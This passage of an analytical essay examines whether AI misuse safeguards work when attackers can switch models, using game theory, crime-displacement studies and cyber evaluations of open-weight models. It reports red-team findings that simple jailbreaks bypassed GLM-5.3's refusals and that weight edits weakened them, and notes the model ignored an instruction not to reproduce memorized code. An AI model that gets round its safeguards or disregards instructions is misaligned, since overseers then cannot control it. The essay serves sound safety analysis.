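An open-weight model with no safeguards is a participant of this kind. Even if its maker changes its mind, it can't recall the copies. If the open model were as good as the frontier, the formula would give the Anarchia result, and A and B would achieve nothing by guarding their models. Because the open model is at 70, attackers can always get at least that much, but the choices A and B make still matter for the 30 units above it. How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier is therefore one of the most important facts in the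 dispute.

The example also suggests that cooperation would break down before the open model caught up. B joins in only if its safeguard removes at least 10 units, enough to cover the $20 million. Once the open model passes 85, B's safeguard removes less than that, so B drops out and A follows, although safeguards could still take up to 15 units away from attackers. By then a weaker safeguard would be enough, and if it also cost less, the companies might keep cooperating for longer.

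A closed rival that refuses to contribute does the same damage as an open-weight model for as long as it refuses. If B stayed at 95 whatever anyone else did, A could remove at most 5 units. The difference from the open-weight case is that B could still change its policy at any time.

Brooks thinks economists have made too much of the island example. A worried islander can get more protection than his neighbor by building a dyke all the way round his own land, though the inland side costs him extra. Similarly, a bank can repair its software and a government can stockpile vaccines against AI attacks without waiting for any developer to act. That weakens the claim that everybody's safety depends on the worst safeguard, though it doesn't make A's own safeguard any more useful.

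### How people play the weakest-link game

Since the good outcome is an equilibrium, one might expect sensible people to reach it. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports experiments that tested this with students. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the experiments in detail.

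Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University each chose an effort level from 1 to 7, without talking to one another. In each round a student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for every level of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for every level of their own effort. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents. After each round the experimenters announced the group's lowest choice, and the same group played again.

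The students' first choices varied widely but soon fell, and by the tenth round 72% were choosing 1, the lowest level of effort. The experimenters then made effort free, so that nobody could lose by choosing 7. 84% chose it at once, rising to 96% by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost of effort, the same students lowered their choices again, and 84% were at the lowest level within five rounds, even though nearly all of them had just been choosing 7.

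The results were very different with two players. Of the students who kept the same partner, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When students changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend.

Crawford attributes the collapse to uncertainty about what other people would do, since the students clearly understood the rules. This uncertainty matters more in larger groups. A student who chooses 1 earns 70 cents for certain. A student who chooses 7 earns $1.30 if everyone else does too, and 10 cents if somebody chooses 1, so 7 pays more on average only if the chance that all the others choose it is above one half. Suppose each of the others is 95% likely to choose 7 and otherwise picks 1. With one partner, the chance is 95%. With 14 others, it is 0.95^14, or about 49%, so a group of 15 people who are each quite reliable can still fail.

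Other experiments were more encouraging. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had subjects move in sequence. The results strongly confirmed the theoretical prediction that free-riding is lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. This fits Varian's point about players who can see each other's choices.

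Only a handful of developers work at the frontier, and they deal with each other year after year, so they resemble the fixed pairs more than the groups of 15. They can also talk to each other. But the students learned the exact minimum after every round, whereas a developer can only estimate how good a rival's classifiers are. The students also earned everything that their cooperation produced, while most of the benefit of preventing an epidemic goes to people outside the companies. Even perfect coordination among developers might therefore settle on a level of protection that is much too low for everyone else.

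### Airlines and tipping

In *Interdependent Security* (2002), written after the September 11 attacks, the economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal study a closely related problem, in which airlines decide whether to pay for checking their passengers' bags for bombs. An airline that checks its own bags is still exposed to bags transferred from other airlines, which at the time almost no airline re-examined. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 got on board this way. Someone had checked it in at Malta, and staff moved it through Frankfurt and London without inspecting it.

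In their example, each of two airlines faces a 20% chance of a bomb in its own bags if it doesn't check them, and a 10% chance of one arriving from the other airline if that airline doesn't check. A bomb costs 1,000, and checking costs 185. The probabilities are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.

If the other airline checks its bags, an airline that pays 185 for checks avoids an expected loss of 200, so it pays. If the other airline doesn't check, an airline that does nothing has an expected loss of 280, with 200 from its own bags and 80 from the other airline's. The second figure is 80 because a bomb in a transferred bag can only destroy a plane that the airline's own bags haven't already destroyed. An airline that pays for checks spends 185 and still has an expected loss of 100 from transferred bags, for a total of 285, which is slightly worse than doing nothing. So either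 both airlines check or neither does, as with A and B.

This happens when checking costs between 180 and 200. Below 180, an airline checks its bags whatever the other does. Between 200 and 280, the airlines face a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither checks although both would be better off if both did. A small difference in cost can therefore change both the problem and its solution. At 185, each airline needs only assurance that the other will check, while at 210 somebody would have to compel or pay them to do it.

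Kunreuther and Heal then applied the same reasoning to computer networks, where one infected machine can infect all the others. The benefit of protecting one's own machine in such a network shrinks toward zero as the number of unprotected machines grows.

In a second paper, *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) asked how a group could get out of the bad equilibrium. They found that changing one member's behavior is sometimes enough. In their example with three airlines, airline 3 passes on many more dangerous bags than the others. Airlines 1 and 2 would pay for checks only if these cost less than 63, but they cost 85. If the government or an airline association makes airline 3 check its bags, the other two become willing to pay up to 90 and start checking voluntarily. Heal and Kunreuther call this tipping. All three airlines gain from it. Airline 3's expected loss was 352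 when nobody checked, and it now pays 200. For airlines 1 and 2 the cost falls from 433 to 85, so they could afford to pay airline 3 to go first.

The members to persuade are those who impose the most risk on everyone else. Heal and Kunreuther prove, under certain assumptions, that the smallest group that can tip the others into taking precautions is generally also the cheapest to persuade. Tipping also requires that a second disaster add less damage than the first, as when a plane has already been destroyed. AI misuse seems to meet a similar condition, since a second unguarded model adds little for an attacker who already has one just as good.

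Tipping works in the example with A and B too. When neither has a safeguard, A would lose $10 million by going first and B would lose $20 million. If a government paid A slightly more than $10 million to install one, B would install its own without payment, because doing so would now remove 25 units of help, a reduction worth $50 million to B. The open model would stay at 70.

There are two reasons to be careful with the airline comparison. In the basic version, a terrorist stopped by one airline goes home, so the airline keeps 180 of the 200 that checking would be worth if there were no other airlines. Attackers who can move to another model take away much more of the benefit, as the 5 units out of 30 show. Heal and Kunreuther consider terrorists who turn to less protected airlines, and find that this makes tipping easier, because every airline that starts checking increases the danger to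 those that don't. But the comparison is also limited because an airline that neglects security loses its own planes, while a developer that neglects safeguards attracts attackers who mostly harm people unconnected to the company. The developer feels this pressure only if investigators trace an attack to its model and somebody makes it pay.

### Where the model misleads

The next-best-offer formula leaves out differences between attackers. A skilled programmer might get the full 70 units from an open-weight model, while a novice who struggles to set it up and check its answers might get 40. For the novice, A's safeguard can remove up to 60 units, twice the amount in the table. A safeguard that stops 90% of what novices ask for may stop only 20% of what a skilled attacker can extract with jailbreaks, which would leave the skilled attacker with 80 units from A's model. A developer would therefore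 be making a mistake if it followed the table and stopped at a strength of 0.3 against the average user, because holding the most capable attackers to 70 units takes a much stronger safeguard.

The number *s* also depends on how hard the attacker tries. In Varian's simple model, one defender and one attacker each choose how much effort to make. If the defender's costs are lower than the attacker's, relative to what each has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him out. If the attacker has the advantage, the defender has to do everything it can and the attacker still keeps trying. A classifier that easily stops a casual attacker could fail against a state-backed team.

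An attacker may also get more help from several models combined than from the best one alone, in which case the formula underestimates the help still available.

Finally, attackers don't know every option, and some give up after a refusal. Suppose that 60% of attackers would move to the open model and 40% would only ever use A's. With A's safeguard at 0.3, everyone gets 70 units, and A has removed 30. With the safeguard at 0.9, the attackers who switch still get 70, but the others get only 10. The average falls to 46, so A has removed 54 units on its own. Each additional 0.1 of strength above 0.3 removes another 4 units on average, whereas the table shows no effect.

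This turns the weakest-link good back into something like a weaker-link good, in which a developer that does more than the others still protects people, but less efficiently. If 5% of attackers stayed with A, each extra tenth would remove only half a unit, and it would be nearly true that protection is only as strong as the least guarded model.

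## Do blocked attackers switch to another model?

In the example with four developers, an altruistic company should install its safeguard alone only if fewer than 87.5% of the attackers it blocks get equal help elsewhere. The real percentage is very hard to observe for AI models. But economists and criminologists have studied for decades what hijackers, burglars and car thieves do when somebody protects their usual target, and their results give some idea of the range.

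### Hijackers and metal detectors

In January 1973, airports in the United States and other countries began installing metal detectors. The economist William Landes found in a 1978 study that hijackings fell sharply over the next three years. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, checked whether terrorists had switched to other kinds of attack. They used quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to estimate how six policies, including the detectors, had changed each kind. Their statistical model allowed the number of attacks of one kind to depend on recent numbers of the others. The detectors reduced hijackings, but kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations increased.

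Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, think it makes sense that kidnappings replaced hijackings, since both can bring a ransom, the release of prisoners and a lot of publicity. According to Bocchino's *For Terrorists, It’s All About Resources*, an article from Enders's university, Enders found that the replacement was one for one, so metal detectors reduced hijackings but not the total number of attacks. The switch may even have led to more deaths, because kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings did. Similarly, when the United States fortified its embassies in the 1970s and 1980s, terrorists attacked fewer embassies and more diplomats outside them. Enders concluded that defensive policies do little, since "terrorists look for the weakest link".

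Other studies of airport security found similar results. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention methods, summarizes a 2006 review in which Lum, Kennedy and Sherley pooled five of them. Tighter security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings per unit of time and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, such as bombings and assassinations. The effect on all attacks combined was not statistically significant. The detectors may still have reduced attacks overall, but the data can't show it. The data also end in 1996, before present-day airport security.

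Some hijackers found ways past the detectors instead. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe hijackings between 1978 and 1981 in which people used plastic guns or threatened to ignite bottles of liquid they said was flammable. The equivalent for an AI model is a jailbreak. Measuring only how many refused attackers switch to a rival's model would therefore miss those who get past the first developer's safeguards with a better prompt.

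### Ordinary crime moves less than people expect

Criminologists call it displacement when crime moves to another place, time or target, and diffusion when protecting one target also reduces crime against unprotected ones.

Guerette and Bowers (2009) started with more than 200 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder or riskier to commit. In 102 of these, researchers had looked for displacement or diffusion, making 574 observations in total. They found displacement in 26% of the observations and diffusion in 27%. According to Cook and MacDonald's summary of the review in *Public Safety Through Private Action*, when crime did move, the amount that moved tended to be smaller than the amount prevented.

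These percentages are less reliable than they look. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* says that two reviewers read each study and recorded whether its evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, which is a fairly loose test. Many of the studies had weak designs, and most didn't allow a comparison between the crime displaced and the crime prevented. Studies can also miss displacement by looking in the wrong place. For example, a study that counted only hijackings after 1973 would have found the metal detectors completely successful.

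Later reviews reached similar conclusions. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, concluded that displacement is "far from inevitable" when police concentrate on small areas, and that crime is more likely to fall in nearby areas than to move there. *Displacement of Crime and Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also found that displacement was not common.

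Cook and MacDonald studied 30 business improvement districts in Los Angeles, where property owners tax themselves to pay for services such as security guards and street cleaning. They estimated that an extra $10,000 spent on security produced more than $200,000 in benefits to society, with very little crime displaced to other areas. They also explain why crime might not move. Some people commit crimes only because an easy and lucrative target is available, and the most lucrative targets are usually the best protected. A jewelry shop, for example, locks up its real jewels and leaves the costume jewelry on open racks, but a thief who can't reach the real jewels may not find the costume jewelry worth stealing.

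This is the same logic as in the next-best-offer formula, where safeguards on the frontier model matter to the extent that the alternatives are worse. It also adds a reason for optimism, because some attackers may not bother with the alternatives if they are bad enough.

### The same car tracker in Boston and in Mexico

The best evidence on how protection affects other people comes from Lojack, a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that police recovered 95% of stolen cars with Lojack, compared with about 60% of all stolen cars.

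A thief can't tell whether a car has a Lojack tracking device, so buying one doesn't make the owner's car any less likely to be stolen than the one parked next to it. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, used this to measure the benefit to everyone else. Lojack began in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 markets by the end of 1994. After it arrived, auto theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Ayres and Levitt estimated that every three devices in a central city prevented one theft a year. Rates of other crimes hardly changed, so thieves didn't seem to be switching to burglary.

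They also estimated that in high-crime areas the benefit to society of an additional device was up to 15 times its cost to society, but that the buyer received less than 10% of that benefit. The market therefore supplied far too few devices, and the discounts some insurers offered were too small to make up the difference. This is a real-market case of the small-share problem in the four-developer example.

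Lojack had a very different effect on other drivers in Mexico. From 2002, Ford installed it in all new cars of certain models in certain states, and its dealers heavily advertised which models had it, so thieves could tell which cars to avoid. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) compared thefts by model, state and year. In the published version, *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, but 18% of the averted thefts shifted to the same models in states without the program.

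His earlier working paper had found that thefts in neighboring states replaced most of the ones Lojack averted. Both versions of the study found that publicity about the device put some unprotected owners at greater risk, but their estimates of the increase differ greatly.

### Visible and hidden precautions

The economist Charles Clotfelter pointed out in 1978 that one victim's incentive to prevent crime can differ from the incentive of victims as a group. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, worked out when individuals do too much and when they do too little. In his model, each household chooses the precautions that minimize its expected losses from theft plus the cost of the precautions. Precautions can have three effects:

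- **Theft reduction**: a thief who breaks in gets away with less.
- **Diversion**: a thief sees the precaution and chooses another house.
- **Deterrence**: theft in general pays less, so thieves do less of it.

A safe that thieves can't see from the street deters burglary but doesn't divert burglars to other houses. Iron bars on the windows do both. A single household ignores deterrence, because its own safe or bars hardly change how much thieves earn overall. Households deciding together would count deterrence and ignore diversion, because diversion only moves burglaries from one of them to another.

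| Who decides | Theft reduction | Diversion | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One household, hidden precaution | Counts | Doesn't exist | Ignores |
| One household, visible precaution | Counts | Counts | Ignores |
| All households together | Count | Doesn't exist | Count |

People therefore always buy fewer hidden precautions than they would agree on as a group. They may buy more or fewer visible ones, depending on whether diversion is worth more to one household than deterrence is to the group.

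Suppose each house on a street has a 10% chance each year of a burglary costing $5,000, an expected loss of $500. Iron bars cost $300 a year. The first household to install them diverts burglars to other houses and cuts its expected loss by almost $500, which gives its neighbors the same reason to install bars. If burglaries fall by half once every house has bars, each household pays $300 to avoid $250 in expected losses. Each is $50 a year worse off than if nobody had bars, but nobody wants to be the only household without them.

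Suppose instead that a safe costs $300 a year and halves what a burglar can take. A household that bought one alone would save only $250 a year, so it doesn't buy one. If every household bought one, and half the burglaries stopped because they were no longer profitable, each household's expected loss would fall from $500 to $125. That saves $375, so each household misses out on a net gain of $75 a year.

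Shavell also calculates what is best for society, counting thieves as part of it. Theft itself then isn't a loss, because the thief gains what the victim loses, and only the effort and the precautions are wasted. This doesn't make sense for an epidemic, which destroys lives without transferring them to anyone. For mass-casualty attacks, the right comparison is with what the potential victims would choose together.

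### Which kind of precaution is a refusal?

A refusal is a visible precaution, which an attacker discovers within seconds of asking. If Claude refuses, he can paste the same question into another service. Switching takes more effort for a burglar, who has to visit a street to see which houses have bars, and it took more effort for hijackers who turned to kidnapping, because they had to plan a different kind of operation.

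If refusals divert attackers to other models, developers might spend more on them than the basic argument implies. The formula for the four developers assumed that A loses the same share of the harm whichever model the attacker uses. But if someone uses A's model in an attack, A may face lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity that it would avoid if the attacker had used B's. A may therefore benefit from driving the attacker to B, even though the attack still happens.

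Suppose A's 5% share of the harm consists of 4% from costs that A bears only when the attacker used A's model, and 1% from costs that any AI-assisted attack imposes on A, such as lost sales across the whole industry. If the expected harm is $400 million and 90% of blocked attackers switch to another model, A saves all of the first part, or $16 million, and a tenth of the second, or $0.4 million. Its total gain is $16.4 million, about eight times the $2 million in the original example.

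That still doesn't cover a $50 million safeguard. But if the first part were 15% instead of 4%, A would save more than $60 million and would buy the safeguard, even though it prevents only $40 million of harm. A would then be overspending, like the households with iron bars. Cook and MacDonald make the same point about private guards, who have no value to the public if they only redistribute crime, however much they are worth to the person who hires them.

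In this example, A overspends only if it expects to pay for at least an eighth of the damage from a disaster involving its model. This seems unlikely for a biological attack, which could be hard to trace. So diversion weakens the prediction of underinvestment but doesn't reverse it. High spending on refusals also isn't good evidence that a developer is protecting the public, because some of that spending may only send attackers to rivals' models.

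Monitoring accounts and reporting attackers to the police can stop an attacker from switching models. He doesn't know whether the developer has flagged his account or given his name to the police, and if he is arrested, he can't move to another model. His arrest also makes people with no connection to the developer safer. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler draw a similar distinction for governments. Metal detectors and fortified embassies push terrorists toward other targets, while capturing terrorists helps every country they threaten, which gives each country a reason to leave the work to the others. If this carries over to AI, developers will tend to spend too little on detecting and reporting attackers, even if they spend plenty on refusing their requests.

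Monitoring would protect users of other models, as Lojack protected other cars in Boston, only if attackers couldn't tell which models were monitored, and they often can. Anthropic announced its 30-day retention rule publicly, and anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer knows that it isn't monitored. This is more like Mexico, where thieves knew which Fords to avoid. An attacker who wants to avoid monitoring can switch to an open-weight model.

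Developers also have reasons to publicize their safeguards. Shavell notes that the owner of a hidden precaution gains by advertising it, for example with a sticker about a car alarm, because thieves will then choose someone else's car. The company that sold Lojack avoided stickers because a thief who knew about the device might prevent recovery. A developer that publishes a full description of its monitoring to reassure the public may likewise help attackers.

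### Is there anywhere to switch to?

Displacement is only a problem if other models will answer the questions that the first one refused. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested this with a benchmark called BioTIER. As SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* explains, 15 specialists with PhD-level knowledge wrote 542 prompts by hand, and reviewers approved them by consensus over three rounds. The prompts belong to three sets:

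| Set | Prompts | What a model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous information | 249 | Refuse everyone |
| Research that could also be misused | 149 | Refuse the public, but help verified researchers |
| Harmless biology, including questions close to the boundary | 144 | Always answer |

SecureBio tested 52 models from 10 major developers, released between 2022 and 2026. On the 398 prompts that a model should refuse to answer for the general public, the least cautious model refused under 10% and the most cautious almost 100%. A handful of highly capable closed models had the strongest safeguards. No open-weight model came close to them, and the most cautious one refused less than half of the prompts.

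The careful models still answered most of the harmless questions. Almost every model answered nearly all of them, many answered every one, and the lowest score was 75%. Models that refused more of the dangerous prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, but these mistakes were mostly on questions close to the boundary. A less cautious developer could therefore refuse much more without making its model useless to biologists, so wrong refusals are not a good excuse for low scores on the dangerous prompts.

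SecureBio concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models "offer little practical security" if capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. It estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead. The warning about safeguards is reasonable, but BioTIER can't establish it alone, because the benchmark records whether a model refuses and SecureBio has not yet added a grade for the quality of the answers. Many of the models that rarely refused were older or smaller, so some of their answers may be wrong or too vague to help. An attacker who switches to one of them loses some capability, and how much depends on what the best open-weight models can do.

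BioTIER also doesn't test jailbreaks, so a determined user might still get past the safeguards of a model that refuses nearly every prompt. Timm and colleagues found in July 2026 that the cost of defeating safeguards differed more than a hundredfold between frontier models.

More recent open-weight models don't seem to be closing the gap in refusals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses in a test by the safety nonprofit SaferAI. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

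The alternatives open to a blocked attacker also change quickly. Over the roughly three months in which SecureBio was finishing its work, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% because Google had added a check to the model's API. The model still answered just as many harmless questions. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 refused less than before, and Claude Opus 4.8 barely changed. An attacker whom Gemini began to block during that period might have found two other models easier to use than before. A developer that wants to match its rivals' safeguards therefore has to keep measuring them.

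### What real attackers do after a refusal

There is plenty of evidence that dangerous people use AI models. Timm and colleagues cite individuals who used them to plan mass shootings and bombings, terrorist groups that used them in combat and in their daily work, and states that used them in cyberattacks. But these cases show only that the attackers got some help. To tell whether blocked attackers switch models, we would need to know whether another model had refused them first, and whether they would have given up if every model had refused.

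There is slightly better evidence that legitimate users switch. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web. This shows that skilled people can use an open-weight model in a real security emergency. Joseph Perla's customers, who wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its safeguards, are another example. Neither case involves an attacker, but attackers probably find switching no harder than other users do.

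A developer that refuses a request usually can't find out what happens next. Its records may show that the user asked a dangerous question, got a refusal and never came back. He may have lost interest, gone to a rival, downloaded an open-weight model or opened another account under a false name. The records also overrepresent people who keep trying, because those who leave immediately produce very little data. Police files cover people who went ahead with a plan or came close, and hardly anyone who gave up after a refusal. An investigator who seizes a suspect's computer may be able to work out which models he tried and in what order, which no single developer can do.

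Even a perfect count of the blocked users who switch models could mislead. Suppose a developer refuses 100 people, of whom 98 were only curious and stop there. The other two want to kill people, and both get equal help from another model. The developer could truthfully report that 98% of the users it blocked gave up, although it had prevented no harm. The four-developer formula depends on the share of expected harm that shifts to other models, and a few determined people probably account for most of that harm.

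Studies outside AI have found anything from a little displacement to complete displacement. If the attackers blocked by A behaved like Mexican car thieves and only 18% of the harm moved elsewhere, A would prevent $328 million of harm by spending $50 million. If they behaved like the terrorists Enders studied, A would prevent none. People planning a mass-casualty attack are probably more like the terrorists, because they are committed to a goal and willing to change their methods. Switching models is also much easier than switching from hijacking to kidnapping. But kidnapping gave the terrorists much of what they wanted from hijacking, whereas a weaker model may not give an attacker what he needs. It therefore seems safest to assume that most determined attackers will try another model but many casual ones won't.

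Developers could measure whether blocked users switch to another model. When Google tightened Gemini's safeguards, it created something like the airport experiment of 1973. If its rivals had counted the dangerous biology questions they received in the weeks before and after, a sudden rise would have suggested that refused users were moving to them. The same method could detect moves between closed models after any large change in safeguards. It would miss users who switched to an open-weight model on their own computer, and companies would have to share counts they normally keep private.

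## How far behind are open-weight models at cyberattacks?

An attacker who switches from a guarded closed model to an open-weight one loses some capability, currently roughly half a year of progress in cyberattacks. In December 2026 Peter Haigh, a senior technical official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, put the lag at four to six months, citing AISI's work, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Barry estimates six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. A US government estimate from September is about four months.

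These figures are similar, but the tests behind them give very different results. The best open-weight models already match closed ones on some tests and are far behind on others.

### How to calculate a lag

Testers give open and closed models the same tasks, find the earliest closed model that does as well as the open one, and subtract the release dates. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and AISI found that it did about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. On those tasks GLM-5.2 was four months behind.

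The estimated lag can depend on which closed model the tester matches to the open one. Suppose the best closed models scored 50 from January and 90 from April, with nothing in between. An open model that scores 60 in June is two months behind if the tester asks when a closed model first reached at least 60, and five months behind if the tester looks for the closest score. We can't infer from either figure when open models will reach 90. Closed models jumped in a similar way in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest gains AISI had seen since it began testing.

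A trend line through the closed models avoids part of the problem, and AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), draws one. In a joint report with AISI on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, CAISI (2026) placed models on a single scale of cyber ability, using a method similar to one that exam boards use. The method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which models solved which tasks, so models that took different tests can be compared. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points above it should succeed about 91% of the time.

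On such a chart, the horizontal distance between open and closed models is the lag in months, and the vertical distance is the gap in ability. If both kinds of model start to improve twice as fast, the lag stays the same and the gap doubles.

A model's lag also depends on whether it is measured from the launch or from the day people can download the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, its next model, for two weeks of safety work. Using the download date adds a week or two to the lag.

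AISI and CAISI also switch off the safeguards of closed models before testing the models, so that refusals don't hide what they can do. In terms of the earlier formula, they compare *q*, the help a model could give without safeguards, and leave out *s*, the share that safeguards remove. An ordinary attacker gets less than *q* from a closed model with its safeguards on, so for him the open model may be less far behind than the lag suggests, or even ahead.

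### GLM-5.3: four months behind, or seven?

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. CAISI described it as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry also ranks it first among open-weight models, but level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, Barry's estimate dates the comparable closed models to January or February, before the April jump, while CAISI's estimate points to April.

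A test by Anthropic supports the shorter lag. It used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of 41 security flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine (arbitrary code execution).

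Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily be chance. On a second benchmark, built by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in only 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks, but Opus 4.6, a leading closed model from February, had no success on them.

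Anthropic competes with Z.ai and markets its own safeguards as an advantage, so it has a reason to stress what an unguarded rival can do. But GLM-5.3's near-tie with Mythos Preview, which came out four months earlier, fits CAISI's estimate. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues also tested the model's refusals. Simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time, while none of the same attacks worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic's researchers then altered GLM-5.3's weights to weaken its refusals, and the altered model could still do most of its normal work.

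Attackers need to find flaws and exploit them, and Z.ai's own results put GLM-5.3 about level with Anthropic's Mythos 5 at the first skill but clearly behind it at the second. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives GLM-5.3 a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

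GLM-5.3 also does worse on long attacks. Irregular, an AI security research firm, found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a separate assessment, although the scenarios were not identical. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks. In other tests it kept reproducing code from memory after Irregular had told it not to, so memory may have helped it on some benchmarks too. Any model, open or closed, could benefit from memorized code when the flaws are already public.

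### AISI's study of July 2026

AISI's first public study of the lag is older but gives the most detail about method. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that were candidates for the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when released.

One part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a single skill such as breaking weak cryptography or working out how a compiled program functions. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need:

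| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model got five attempts per task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI repeated the exercise with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and found the same matches.

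The other part used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. The main one, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers on four subnetworks and a 32-step attack path. AISI thinks a human expert would need around 20 hours to finish it. Each model got ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier even when it was new. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this range, longer than AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months.

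AISI trusts its range results less than its narrow-task results because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the skill to get past step 11, or it may have failed to follow a long plan. An attacker could help with the second problem by steering the model himself. The ranges had no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI didn't tune its set-up to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

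The lag of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months AISI had found in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. But AISI warned that the result did not predict whether open models would repeat the April jump, because GLM-5.2 had only matched closed models from before the jump. GLM-5.3's ExploitBench result, two months later, suggests that open models can quickly repeat at least part of the jump.

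### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 came out between the two GLM models, and AISI and CAISI tested it together within a week of its launch. It beat GLM-5.2 on everything they ran but was far below the best American models:

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The 76% figure comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models averaged 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weak scores. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

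The institutes called the assessment preliminary. CAISI used only one benchmark, ExploitBench, to place Kimi K3 on its scale, so that estimate is less certain than those for other models. ExploitBench also covers only a narrow kind of attack. David Brumley of the security firm Bugcrowd, which launched the benchmark with Carnegie Mellon, warned against extending its results to web applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026).

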